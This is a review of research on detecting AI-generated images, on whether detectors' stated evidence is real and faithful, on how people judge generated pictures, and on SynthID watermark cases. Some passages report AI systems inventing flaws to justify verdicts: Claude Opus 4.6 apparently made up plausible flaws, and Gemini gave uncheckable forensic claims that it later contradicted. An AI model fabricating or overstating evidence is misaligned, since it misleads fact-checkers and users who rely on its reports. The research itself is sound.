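FakeVLM's result in the FOX tests is hard to reconcile with its 71.1% accuracy on FakeFrontier. It seems to have labelled almost every picture in the FOX tests as generated. One test, for example, paired 190 pictures from the generator Halfmoon with 1,000 photographs at a time. Labelling them all as generated would give an accuracy of 16.0%, and FakeVLM scored 16.6%. Two teams ran the same published detector and saw different behaviour, perhaps because they prepared the pictures differently, so small differences between detectors that nobody retrained deserve little weight.

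### Whether better localisation goes with better detection

In *UniAIDet*, Zhang and Wan (2025) compared detectors with and without localisation on 80,000 pictures, including photographs and art, some real and the rest from 20 generative models. For edited pictures, they pasted the changed region back into the original, as in the Inpainting Exchange test. This procedure should favour detectors that examine regions.

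| Detector | Accuracy, photographs | Generated caught | Real labelled real | IoU with generated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 79.9% | 59.8% | 99.5% | – |
| DRCT | 75.1% | 51.8% | 98.0% | – |
| FakeShield | 68.5% | 82.1% | 55.4% | 0.176 |
| HiFi-Net | 60.7% | 22.7% | 97.5% | 0.038 |
| SIDA | 60.2% | 49.8% | 70.5% | 0.100 |

The three detectors that localise were less accurate than most of the label-only ones and located the generated regions poorly. Nobody retrained the detectors on common data, so their design may not be the cause. FakeShield flagged 44.6% of the real photographs here and 18.7% in FakeFrontier, so its bias towards one label depends on the dataset, as with LTD and AIDE.

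Zhang and Wan then plotted results separately for each editing model, using SIDA on art and FakeShield on photographs. In both cases, the detector caught a larger share of edits from the editing models on which its IoU was higher. They conclude that detection and localisation do not conflict and that developers should consider them together.

The plots do not show that learning to localise improves detection. Large or crude edits are easier both to detect and to outline, so the two scores would rise together even if the detector's two outputs were unrelated. If a detector draws no mask on a picture it labels real, each missed edit also lowers the IoU. The pattern does not hold across datasets either, since SIDA was more accurate on art than on photographs (65.0% compared with 60.2%) but located the generated regions in art less well. The joint training on X-AIGD is a better test because it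 changed what the network learned, and accuracy stayed the same.

### What evidence can take credit for

The gains clearly due to evidence are small. Removing invalid claims from Defake-o3's training data added 1.8 points on FakeFrontier, mostly by reducing false alarms. Adding explanations and boxes to the single-round model on TRACE gained 1.7 points on familiar generators. Both gains are smaller than the variation between Defake-o3's training runs, which seems to be several points.

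The case for reasoning is stronger, with a gain of 9.5 points on FakeFrontier, although that reasoning consisted of looking for evidence. Reasoning could also explain part of the large benefit that Ji and colleagues found in the FakeXplain study, where the label-only model probably wrote nothing before its verdict. FOX's lead comes from its pretrained network and the way its developers adapted it.

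The largest gap, between Defake-o3 and the retrained label-only detectors, remains partly unexplained because those detectors are weak. CNNSpot, NPR and AIDE date from 2020 to 2024, and none uses DINOv3. FOX's detector, also trained on labels alone, had AUCs of 0.949 on GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.950 on Z-Image-Turbo. FakeFrontier includes both generators, but the two tests use different photographs and generated images. Two more training runs on GroundFake would resolve much of the uncertainty about the gap. One would train DINOv3 on labels, and the other would train Qwen3-VL on labels, letting it reason but not rewarding it for evidence. If either model came close to Defake-o3's 92.3% on FakeFrontier, evidence would not be needed to explain Defake-o3's accuracy.

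## Tests of whether stated evidence is in the image and drives the verdict

A claimed flaw may be missing from the image, or it may be present but have had no effect on the verdict. People can check whether the flaw is present by looking at the image, but testing whether it affected the verdict requires experiments on the detector.

### How EviDet ties its verdict to a map

In *EviDet*, Zhang and colleagues make that second check part of training. Their detector sorts pictures into real, fully synthetic and edited, in three steps:

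1. Shrink the picture to 90%, 75% and 60% of its size and enlarge each copy again. Extract the fine detail from the original and from each copy, and average the differences. The result is the resampling residual.
2. Combine the residual with features from a DINOv3 network and give each of 1,024 patches an evidence value between 0 and 1.
3. Average the patch features, giving more weight to patches with higher evidence values, and classify the picture from that average.

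The residual is about twice as strong in photographs as in fully synthetic pictures, probably because photographs contain noise and texture that resizing destroys. In synthetic pictures it is more concentrated around edges. Its strength alone therefore does not measure how fake a picture is, and the network has to learn which responses matter.

This weighting is too mild to force the verdict to depend on the map, so training adds two more classifications of each fake picture that the detector already recognises. One mostly keeps the features of the highlighted patches, and the other mostly removes them. The share of a patch that the "keep" version retains is

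M = sigmoid((e − mean e) / τ)

Here e is the patch's evidence value and τ, which falls to 0.3 during training, controls how sharp the selection is. If the mean is 0.3, a patch with a value of 0.9 keeps 88% of its features and one with a value of 0 keeps 27%. The "drop" version retains the remaining 12% and 73%. The added loss is

L = 0.15 × (−log P_keep) + 0.10 × max(0, m − (P_full − P_drop))

Each P is the probability that the picture is fake, whether synthetic or edited. The first term penalises the network if the highlighted patches alone no longer look fake. The second penalises it if removing those patches lowers the fake probability by less than m, which rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

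### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Zhang and colleagues test the finished map with two measures from research on language models. Sufficiency is the fall in fake probability when only the highlighted patches remain, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those patches are removed, so a high value is good. If a picture's fake probability is 0.95 in full, 0.90 with only the highlighted patches and 0.20 without them, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.75.

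The table compares several ways of choosing patches for the same trained detector, with the same number of patches each time.

| Patches chosen by | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EviDet's map | 0.065 | 0.788 |
| DINOv3 attention | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Resampling residual | 0.117 | 0.508 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Random choice | 0.062 | 0.054 |

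Random patches did as well as EviDet's map on sufficiency, so that measure alone is not very informative here. One would expect this if traces of generation are spread across the image and the selected area is large. Comprehensiveness distinguishes the methods far better. Grad-CAM did poorly on both measures, consistent with its failure in the deletion tests by Kuturin and colleagues.

The comparison favours EviDet's map because training rewarded the detector for responding to these same two changes. The result still holds, since the detector does depend on the patches its map highlights, but it gives little evidence of how well such a map would explain a detector trained without that reward.

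Zhang and colleagues also tested a detector trained without the keep-and-drop step. Removing the top 20% of patches on its map lowered its fake probability by 0.404, and removing the top half lowered it by 0.710, while removing random patches changed it by at most 0.054. The map therefore identified patches that affected the verdict even without the extra training. In the main comparison, however, a map from a detector trained without this step had a comprehensiveness of only 0.040. These results are hard to reconcile unless the main comparison applied one detector's map to another detector, so it is unclear how much the keep-and-drop step adds to faithfulness.

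In another odd result from the test on the ordinary detector, keeping only the top 20% of patches lowered the fake probability by 0.553, while keeping a random 20% raised it slightly. A classifier's response when most features are missing may be a poor guide to how it treats a whole image.

These tests remove features from inside the network rather than pixels from the picture, and DINOv3 has already mixed information from other patches into each patch's features. The tests therefore show that the verdict depends on the features at a highlighted position, but the cue itself may lie elsewhere in the picture.

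### Accurate and faithful, but hard for people to read

EviDet was trained on real pictures and pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was 97.7% accurate overall on pictures from four generators that were not in its training data: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The next best detector reached 84.5%. EviDet's lowest score was 92.4%, on FLUX.1. In a separate test, a version trained on different data was 82.9% accurate on pictures from VAR, an autoregressive generator.

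The keep-and-drop step raised accuracy on familiar data from 92.6% to 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on the four unseen generators, so it is unclear how much the step contributed to the 97.7%. The DINOv3 network may account for much of that result, as it seems to in FOX, which learned detection from labels alone.

The map uses no human descriptions of flaws. In fully synthetic pictures, it typically selects 55% of the frame, which is too much for a person to check and need not contain anything visibly wrong. In edited pictures, it typically selects 19%, and its IoU with the edited region is 0.642. A reader can use the map to see where to look in an edited picture, but a well-made edit may have no visible flaw. FakeXplainer's boxes, by contrast, mark things people can see, but Ji and colleagues did not test whether removing those things would change the verdict.

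EviDet's written explanations come from a language model that receives the detector's features, its verdict and the map. To make the text depend on the map, the program computes the probability of each possible next word twice, once with the real map and once with an empty one. It then scores the word as

2 × log p(with map) − log p(empty map)

Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the map, while "border" has 0.20 with it and 0.05 without it. Ordinary decoding favours "lighting". Contrastive decoding adjusts the scores to −1.20 for "lighting" and −0.22 for "border", so it favours "border". This method discourages stock phrases that would fit any picture.

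The resulting sentences are still less well supported than the map, because the keep-and-drop tests cover regions but not the words a language model later attaches to them. In one failure, EviDet correctly flagged a photograph with an edited stop sign, and its map was strongest on the sign, but the text also described the post and two pedestrians as edited. In another, it labelled a synthetic picture of a campsite as real and described the shadows as natural.

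### Counting unsupported flaws

*TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often detectors' explanations mention flaws that are not there. It covers fake images, video and audio of people, each paired with an authentic counterpart. At least three annotators compared each fake with its counterpart and ticked the types of flaw they found, such as "unnatural texture" or "shadow inconsistency". The types that a majority ticked became the reference list. A language model converts each detector's explanation into a list of the same types.

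The benchmark compares the two lists with three main measures:

- Cover is the share of the annotators' flaw types that the explanation mentions.
- CHAIR is the share of the explanation's flaw types that the annotators did not find.
- Hal is the share of explanations with a CHAIR above zero, meaning at least one unsupported type.

If the annotators found four types and an explanation lists five, two of them correct, Cover is 2/4 = 0.5 and CHAIR is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The explanation also counts towards Hal.

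CHAIR is set to 1 when a detector labels a fake as real or mentions no flaw on the annotators' list, so it mixes missed fakes with invented flaws. A genuine flaw that the annotators overlooked also counts as invented, and a flaw of the right type can count as supported even if the detector gives the wrong location.

The table shows results on the image part of the benchmark, where the systems had to decide for themselves whether each picture was fake.

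| System | Accuracy | Cover | CHAIR | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviDet | 70.5% | 0.385 | 0.540 | 0.840 |
| EviDet, ordinary decoding | 70.5% | 0.247 | 0.726 | 0.933 |
| EviDet, no keep-and-drop training | 65.0% | 0.210 | 0.743 | 0.964 |
| SIDA-7B | 66.3% | 0.090 | 0.856 | 0.990 |
| FakeVLM | 47.4% | 0.006 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 0.421 | 0.557 | 0.933 |

The keep-and-drop step raised EviDet's accuracy on these pictures from 65.0% to 70.5%. EviDet was trained on other data, so this is some evidence that the step helps under distribution shift.

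Contrastive decoding reduced EviDet's CHAIR from 0.726 to 0.540. The detector and its verdicts were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the explanations, not from catching more fakes. Still, 84% of the explanations counted as containing a hallucination. Some of these were for fakes the detector missed, and the published figures do not list those cases separately.

Long answers also tend to score badly on Hal, because one unsupported type is enough to count against an answer. When Jiang-Lin and colleagues told the models that every picture was fake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Cover (0.641) but a Hal of 0.995. Its answers were about twice as long as those of other models.

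SIDA-7B did better than FakeVLM on every measure but still mentioned only 9% of the annotators' flaw types. FakeVLM's CHAIR of 0.995 overstates its rate of unsupported flaws, because the score also penalises missed fakes and explanations with no listed flaw. When it was told the pictures were fake, its CHAIR was 0.779, so most of the flaws it described were still unsupported. Xiao and colleagues also found FakeVLM's explanations vague or ungrounded, with phrases such as "inconsistent light source". They report that LEGION's text sometimes contradicts its own mask.

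EviDet outperformed these two detectors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no special training for this task, was slightly more accurate than EviDet and had a higher Cover and a similar CHAIR. *EviDet* leaves proprietary models out of its comparison.

Across the 22 models in TriDF, those that reported more nonexistent flaws tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of about −0.60. Jiang-Lin and colleagues conclude that hallucination can disrupt detection. A simpler explanation is that models with poorer vision are worse at both describing flaws and detecting fakes. To show that hallucination itself causes wrong verdicts, researchers would have to insert or remove false claims and see whether the verdict changes.

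### Noticing a flaw, locating it and identifying it

TriDF checks whether an explanation lists the right types of flaw. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses four multiple-choice questions about the same flaw: whether a flaw is visible, which part of the picture contains it, which box contains it, and which description fits it. A model answers each question with no memory of the others, and can choose "none of these" for the last three.

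The benchmark has 950 images and 3,681 questions written by people. Half the images (475) contain one obvious flaw, and 356 are real photographs of similar scenes. The remaining 119 are generated images from before an editing model added a flaw, so they lack the flaw in the question. They may have other flaws, so the researchers did not ask whether these images contain any flaw.

They tested 20 multimodal language models available by spring 2026. The table gives percentages for five of them and for people.

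| | Flawed: flaw noticed | Flawed: all four right | Real: no flaw reported | Real: all four right | Flaw absent, generated: all three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 53.3 | 50.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 32.6 | 93.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 84.9 |
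| People | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed nearly every flaw but answered all four questions correctly for only 53.3% of the flawed pictures. Most of its failures were partial, and it noticed a flaw but got all three remaining questions wrong in just 5.5% of cases. It also reported a flaw in about half of the real photographs. GLM-4.6V was nearly perfect on real photographs only because it almost never reported a flaw in any picture.

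The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors on unflawed pictures. The last three questions begin "If there is a clearly visible artifact", which encourages a model to pick one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite correctly reported no flaw in 93.3% of real photographs, yet it chose a nonexistent flaw in at least one follow-up question for most of them. Asking a detector to explain a "generated" verdict similarly encourages it to name a flaw, because the request assumes there is one.

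Claude Opus 4.6 resisted that pressure on real photographs but not on generated pictures. It answered every question correctly for 96.3% of the photographs and 0.8% of the generated pictures. It may have detected that the pictures were generated and then invented a plausible flaw to explain the correct verdict.

The researchers also tested three specialised models on the box question. LEGION did best but chose the right box for fewer than half of the flawed pictures. SIDA-7B and PAL4VST, another model that marks flaws, were close to chance. The test turned their masks into a choice among four boxes, so none of the three could answer "none of these".

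People's near-perfect scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the pictures. The researchers picked 356 flawed images from about 13,000 generated ones, keeping only simple scenes with an easily described flaw. The benchmark shows that models can miss or misidentify obvious flaws, but it doesn't measure how often people would find a flaw in an ordinary generated picture.

### Overlap with reference text or boxes

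Many studies compare an explanation with a reference written by a person or another model. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The score is the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that this sequence makes up. If the reference is "The fingers on the left hand merge together," the false statement "The fingers on the left hand look natural" shares six of eight words and scores 0.75. "Two digits fuse at the knuckle" describes the flaw correctly but scores 0.14.

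Contrastive decoding reduced EviDet's unsupported claims on TriDF. On SID-Set, the dataset EviDet was trained on, its ROUGE-L score barely changed, going from 42.3 to 42.1 out of 100, while a measure based on similarity of meaning rose from 78.3 to 82.2. Such measures can still miss a small difference that matters, such as an explanation that names the wrong hand.

In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared word overlap with grades from DeepfakeJudge, a model they trained to grade explanations from 1 to 5 given the image. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest grade, 3.59, and SIDA-13B had the lowest, 2.32, but their scores on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, were almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.16. If the grades are right, word overlap barely distinguished the best explanations from the worst.

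Overlap with annotators' boxes is more informative than overlap with their sentences about whether the evidence is in the image, because a box has to be in the right place. But neither can establish faithfulness, because the annotators made their references without knowing what the detector used. A detector could learn to reproduce the boxes or sentences with one part of its network and reach its verdict with another, as apparently happened in the joint training on X-AIGD.

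### Models as judges of explanations

Human checking is slow, so researchers increasingly use multimodal language models to grade explanations. Defake-o3's training used one such judge. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these judges agree with people. Its benchmark, XAIGID-RewardBench, has about 3,000 items, each with one picture and two explanations. Annotators could prefer either explanation, call a tie, or reject both.

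In cases with a clear winner, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotators 88.76% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 98.30% of the time. With all four options included, the best judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the human choice on 68.92% of the full set, while the two annotators agreed on 68.0% of a sample of 100 items. The gap between people and models disappears on the complete task mainly because people often disagree about whether an explanation is good enough.

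The 88.76% may also leave out cases where the judge chose no winner. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 82.28% on the same measure but matched only 29.37% of human choices overall. Annotators picked a winner for about 2,600 of the 3,000 items, so both figures can be correct only if the 82.28% excludes many of those 2,600.

Human preference is a doubtful standard for judging explanations. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 92.3% of the pictures, but annotators preferred its explanation in only 33% of the comparisons that had a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 78.9% of the pictures and won 94% of such comparisons. Explanations written by annotators ranked below the longer, more detailed ones from both Gemini models. Yang and colleagues told annotators not to reward length, and their scoring guide covered invented details, but it also covered how well an explanation argued its case. A judge trained to match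 these preferences could learn to reward persuasive writing.

DeepfakeJudge tries to base the grade more closely on the image. Six annotators drew boxes around flaws in fake images and described them, and GPT-4o-mini turned these notes into reference explanations. Another model wrote worse versions at four levels of quality. An evaluator model graded each version and returned it for revision if the grade did not match the intended level. Kuckreja and colleagues then paraphrased every explanation five times, so that the judge could not rely on wording alone, and trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the results.

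The larger version chose the better of two explanations in 96.2% of test pairs. The same process produced the training and test pairs, so this score mostly measures whether it can recognise explanations that a model had made worse on purpose, and real errors may be less obvious.

The trained judge scored 98.9% on pairs that people had also judged. But Kuckreja and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both annotators agreed, about 90 of 100, so the judge made roughly one error on the easier cases. Qwen3-VL-235B, which had no training as a judge, scored 99.4% on the same pairs.

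DeepfakeJudge also receives the picture's true label, which is available in a benchmark but not to someone checking an unfamiliar picture. Without the label, a judge could make the same mistake as the detector and approve a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict. Jiang-Lin and colleagues avoided model judges in TriDF because such judges have biases and text in an explanation could manipulate them. They still use a language model to convert explanations into lists, a narrower task than deciding which explanation is better.

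Even a perfect judge of this kind could not test faithfulness, because it is given the picture and the explanation but not how the detector responds to changes in the picture. In the invented fruit stall example, it would correctly approve the claim about the garbled sign, even though the sign hardly affected the detector's score.

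## Studies of people and of detectors in use

Even true and faithful evidence does not help a person who cannot see it in the image or who accepts the detector's verdict without looking.

### How often people recognise generated pictures

US adults recognise pictures from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time (Emberson and Das, 2026). *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* appeared on 3 December in *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the AI research group Epoch AI.

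Guessing would give 50%. If real and generated pictures count equally, an accuracy of 71% means that people say "generated" 42 percentage points more often for generated pictures than for photographs. At 54%, the gap is only 8 points. If the figures cover only generated pictures, they measure recall, and someone could score 54% by labelling 54% of all pictures "generated" at random.

Accuracy varies widely in other studies. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an accuracy of 54% among 165 people, but had deliberately chosen difficult Midjourney pictures. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*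 (2026), young adults did much better, correctly classifying 85.7% of real portraits and 84.7% of generated ones, including 80.4% of those from ChatGPT's GPT-4o. Accuracy therefore depends on the subject and on how the researchers picked the images, and it can be well above chance even for fairly recent generators.

Much of this unaided recognition rests on the overall look of an image rather than on a flaw that could be marked with a box. When the young adults ticked the cues they had used, 68.6% chose a painting-like look and 65.3% chose texture, compared with 42.8% for the eyes. Participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024) often gave their "general impression" as the main reason for a decision. Such an impression can be right, but a second person cannot check it against the picture as they could check the number of fingers.

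Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained people to look for six characteristics of generated faces, and that some reached near-perfect accuracy. The training covered only faces, and it may need updating when generators change, as a detector's training does.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

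A person may mistake a generated picture for a photograph because it has no visible flaw or because they missed one. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture, which is little time to inspect every hand and sign. If a detector points to a merged finger, the person only has to judge that finger and doesn't have to search for it, just as the highlighted path in Fok and Weld's maze spares people from searching for a route.

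Xiao and colleagues' annotators found many flaws even in pictures from FLUX.1-dev, which suggests that generated pictures often contain flaws people can find. However, the annotators knew that the pictures were generated, and the generators were older than the newest ones now in use. The fall from 71% to 54% is a reason to expect fewer obvious flaws in recent pictures, but it does not measure how many flaws someone who knew where to look could still see.

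People asked to confirm a detector's claim may see a flaw simply because the detector reported one. Suppose that half of a detector's claims are true and that people confirm 80% of the true ones. A confirmed claim is then true 94% of the time if they also confirm 5% of the false ones, but only 57% of the time if they confirm 60% of the false ones. A test of visible-flaw evidence on new generators would therefore need false claims as well as true ones, including claims about real photographs like those in Deng and colleagues' annotation batches.

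### Where people and detectors look

A detector trained only on labels can also direct a person's attention if its heatmap highlights the right places. In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Austrian Institute of Technology. They trained four detectors and applied 16 explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and several related methods. They then showed 52 generated pictures to 100 people aged 18 to 50, who clicked on one or two points that looked artificial and explained their choice in writing.

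The researchers drew a circle around every click and added the circles together into a map of where participants had seen signs of generation. They compared this map with each heatmap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that do not overlap. The heatmap method that best matched the participants' map varied with the detector and the kind of picture. Agreement was highest for pictures without people and was also high for Midjourney, the most realistic generator in the set. It was lower for DALL-E 2, where the flaws most obvious to participants differed from what the detectors responded to. When a picture contained a person, participants tended to click on the face or hands.

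The 16 methods also provide fewer than 16 independent explanations, because Grad-CAM and seven of its close relatives produced very similar maps.

Poletti and colleagues then sorted the clicks by the reasons people had written. For each kind of reason, they looked for the combination of detector and method that came closest to those clicks.

| Reason for the click | Best average similarity |
|---|---|
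| Unnaturally blurred background | 0.18 |
| Nonsense writing | 0.22 |
| Perspective and lighting | 0.29 |
| Texture and details | 0.38 |
| Shape and anatomy | 0.38 |
| Odd depiction of a famous person | 0.43 |
| All reasons about visual quality | 0.47 |
| All reasons about realism of content | 0.46 |

They conclude that the detectors respond to a combination of low-level features and not to single concepts such as garbled writing. The scores support this only weakly, because cosine similarity depends on how much of the picture the clicks cover. Each circle had a radius of 8.8% of the image size, so it covers about 2.4% of a square picture. Eight separate, equally strong circles cover 19%, and a uniform map would have a similarity of √0.19, or 0.44, to them. With two circles, it would score 0.22. Single reasons involve fewer clicks, so they would tend to score lower even if the heatmaps were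 equally uninformative about all of them. Comparing the clicks with a random map and a central blob, as Kuturin and colleagues did in their audit, would show how much of the agreement is real.

Participants also never saw the heatmaps, so the survey measured what they noticed, not which explanations they preferred. Poletti and colleagues treat the faithfulness of the 16 methods as established by the papers that introduced them. The deletion tests on other image detectors contradict this for Grad-CAM, so a heatmap that agrees with people's clicks may still misrepresent what the detector relied on.

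*Human vs. AI* found no significant overlap between the areas people selected and those that most activated its detector. People concentrated on distinct objects, while the detector responded mainly to fine detail and edges. Given this result and the low overlap in Xiao and colleagues' audit, a heatmap from a label-only detector is a poor guide to flaws that people can confirm.

### Whether evidence improves decisions

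The most direct experiment would randomly assign people to see a bare verdict, a verdict with marked regions, or a verdict with a written explanation. Some verdicts would be wrong, and the experiment would record accuracy and how often people accepted the wrong ones. FakeXplain collected preference votes, which did not measure accuracy or acceptance of wrong verdicts.

Average accuracy alone would be misleading, because whether checking helps depends on how accurate the detector is. Suppose evidence leads people to reject 30% of wrong verdicts and 10% of correct ones. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, they would be right 84% of the time, which is worse than accepting every verdict. With a detector that is right 60% of the time, they would be right 66% of the time, which is better. Checking would make no difference to accuracy if the detector were right 75% of the time. Evidence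 could therefore lower accuracy on familiar generators and still help under distribution shift.

Written explanations often describe flaws that are not in the image, which makes this trade-off worse. A reader who looks for such a flaw in a generated image and does not find it may reject a correct verdict.

The most closely related experiment on reliance on AI advice is about lie detection. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people judged whether statements were true, received advice from an AI system and could then revise their answers. The systems varied in quality, and only some participants were told how accurate theirs was. People advised by the low- and medium-quality systems ended up less accurate than they had been on their own, unless they were told the system's accuracy. Those who were told relied less on weak advice.

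This experiment tested information about the adviser, not evidence about the case, so it doesn't show whether a box on a picture would have the same effect. It suggests that people need to know how reliable a detector is on pictures like the one they are judging. Distribution shift makes this information hard to provide. A developer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy on pictures from familiar generators, and readers might then trust the detector too much on pictures from a new one.

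*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people can also trust AI too little, again outside image detection. This matters for images too, because a person who rejects every "generated" verdict gains nothing from a good detector.

People also rarely withhold judgment. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people judged real and generated pictures presented as legal evidence, and 146 of their 2,720 answers were "unsure". Multimodal language models gave that answer 9 times in 5,600. The study also examines whether people and models fail on different pictures, because a person and a model together can outperform the more accurate of the two only if they do.

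### Google's watermark detector

Fact-checkers increasingly use watermarks as evidence. Google's image generators add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the pictures they make, and Google's detector searches for it. Detectors of visual traces instead estimate whether a picture resembles generated ones.

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them said the images were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

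The phrase "made or edited" covers both pictures created entirely by AI and existing pictures modified with it. Google told Full Fact that a watermark cannot distinguish between the two, according to the charity's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. A politician could honestly describe a photograph as real without knowing that someone had retouched it with an AI tool. The detector might also have reported a watermark that was not there, or the person who posted the picture might have been wrong about its origin. Running the detector on both the original camera file and the published copy would help to separate these explanations, because a watermark found only in the copy would point to later editing.

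Users can verify little of the check's result themselves. If a detector draws a box around a malformed hand, they can look at the hand, but with an invisible watermark they must rely on the software that reads it. Gizmodo quotes Google's announcement that its chatbot, Gemini, would check for SynthID and "use its own reasoning" to give context. Gemini's answer may therefore include claims that don't come from the watermark reader, and users may be unable to tell which ones they are.

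In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a doctored photograph of an arrested activist that the White House had posted. Gemini replied that "technical markers" in the files showed the use of Google's AI tools, and Google confirmed that SynthID had detected a watermark. Gemini later contradicted this finding. Gemini's first answer was specific enough to sound like forensic evidence, but readers had no way to check it.

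In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini missed the watermark in a file if staff had already given it a file without one in the same chat. Several staff members reproduced this with different images and videos. The site suspects that building the detector into a chatbot causes the failure, and contrasts Gemini with OpenAI's standalone tool.

Watermarks have also exposed fakes that visible flaws might not have. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. SynthID is no longer limited to Google's generators. In *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026), Full Fact used it to trace a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools.

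Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are generated, 30% of those carry a readable watermark, and no photographs do. Finding no watermark then lowers the probability that a picture is generated only from 50% to 41%. The imbalance is the same as with visible flaws, but its cause is different. A realistic picture can still carry a watermark, and a crude one will pass the check if its generator adds none.

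### What individual cases say about error rates

Full Fact's five images are not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, even if all five verdicts were wrong. Five errors would be 10% of 50 photographs but 0.1% of 5,000, and journalists tend to investigate pictures that already seem disputed. Successes such as the McConnell picture cannot be used to calculate a rate either, because fact-checkers have less reason to publish an article about a check that found nothing.

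The head of ZeroGPT, which makes a detector that judges visual traces, told the news-rating company NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all cause the tool to flag real photographs as AI-generated. He added that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. Another company, ScamAI, gives its detection accuracy as 95.3%. If that held for real photographs, its tool would wrongly flag about 470 out of every 10,000, so a journalist could collect many striking errors without disproving the figure.

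Individual cases are better at showing how a tool fails than how often. Lead Stories' test is informative because its staff changed the order of the files and repeatedly got the same failure, but it does not show how often ordinary users would encounter it. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require running the detector on a random sample of photographs of known origin, processed as they are on the platforms where people see them. If it flagged none of 300, one could be 95% confident that the rate for such photographs was below 1%.
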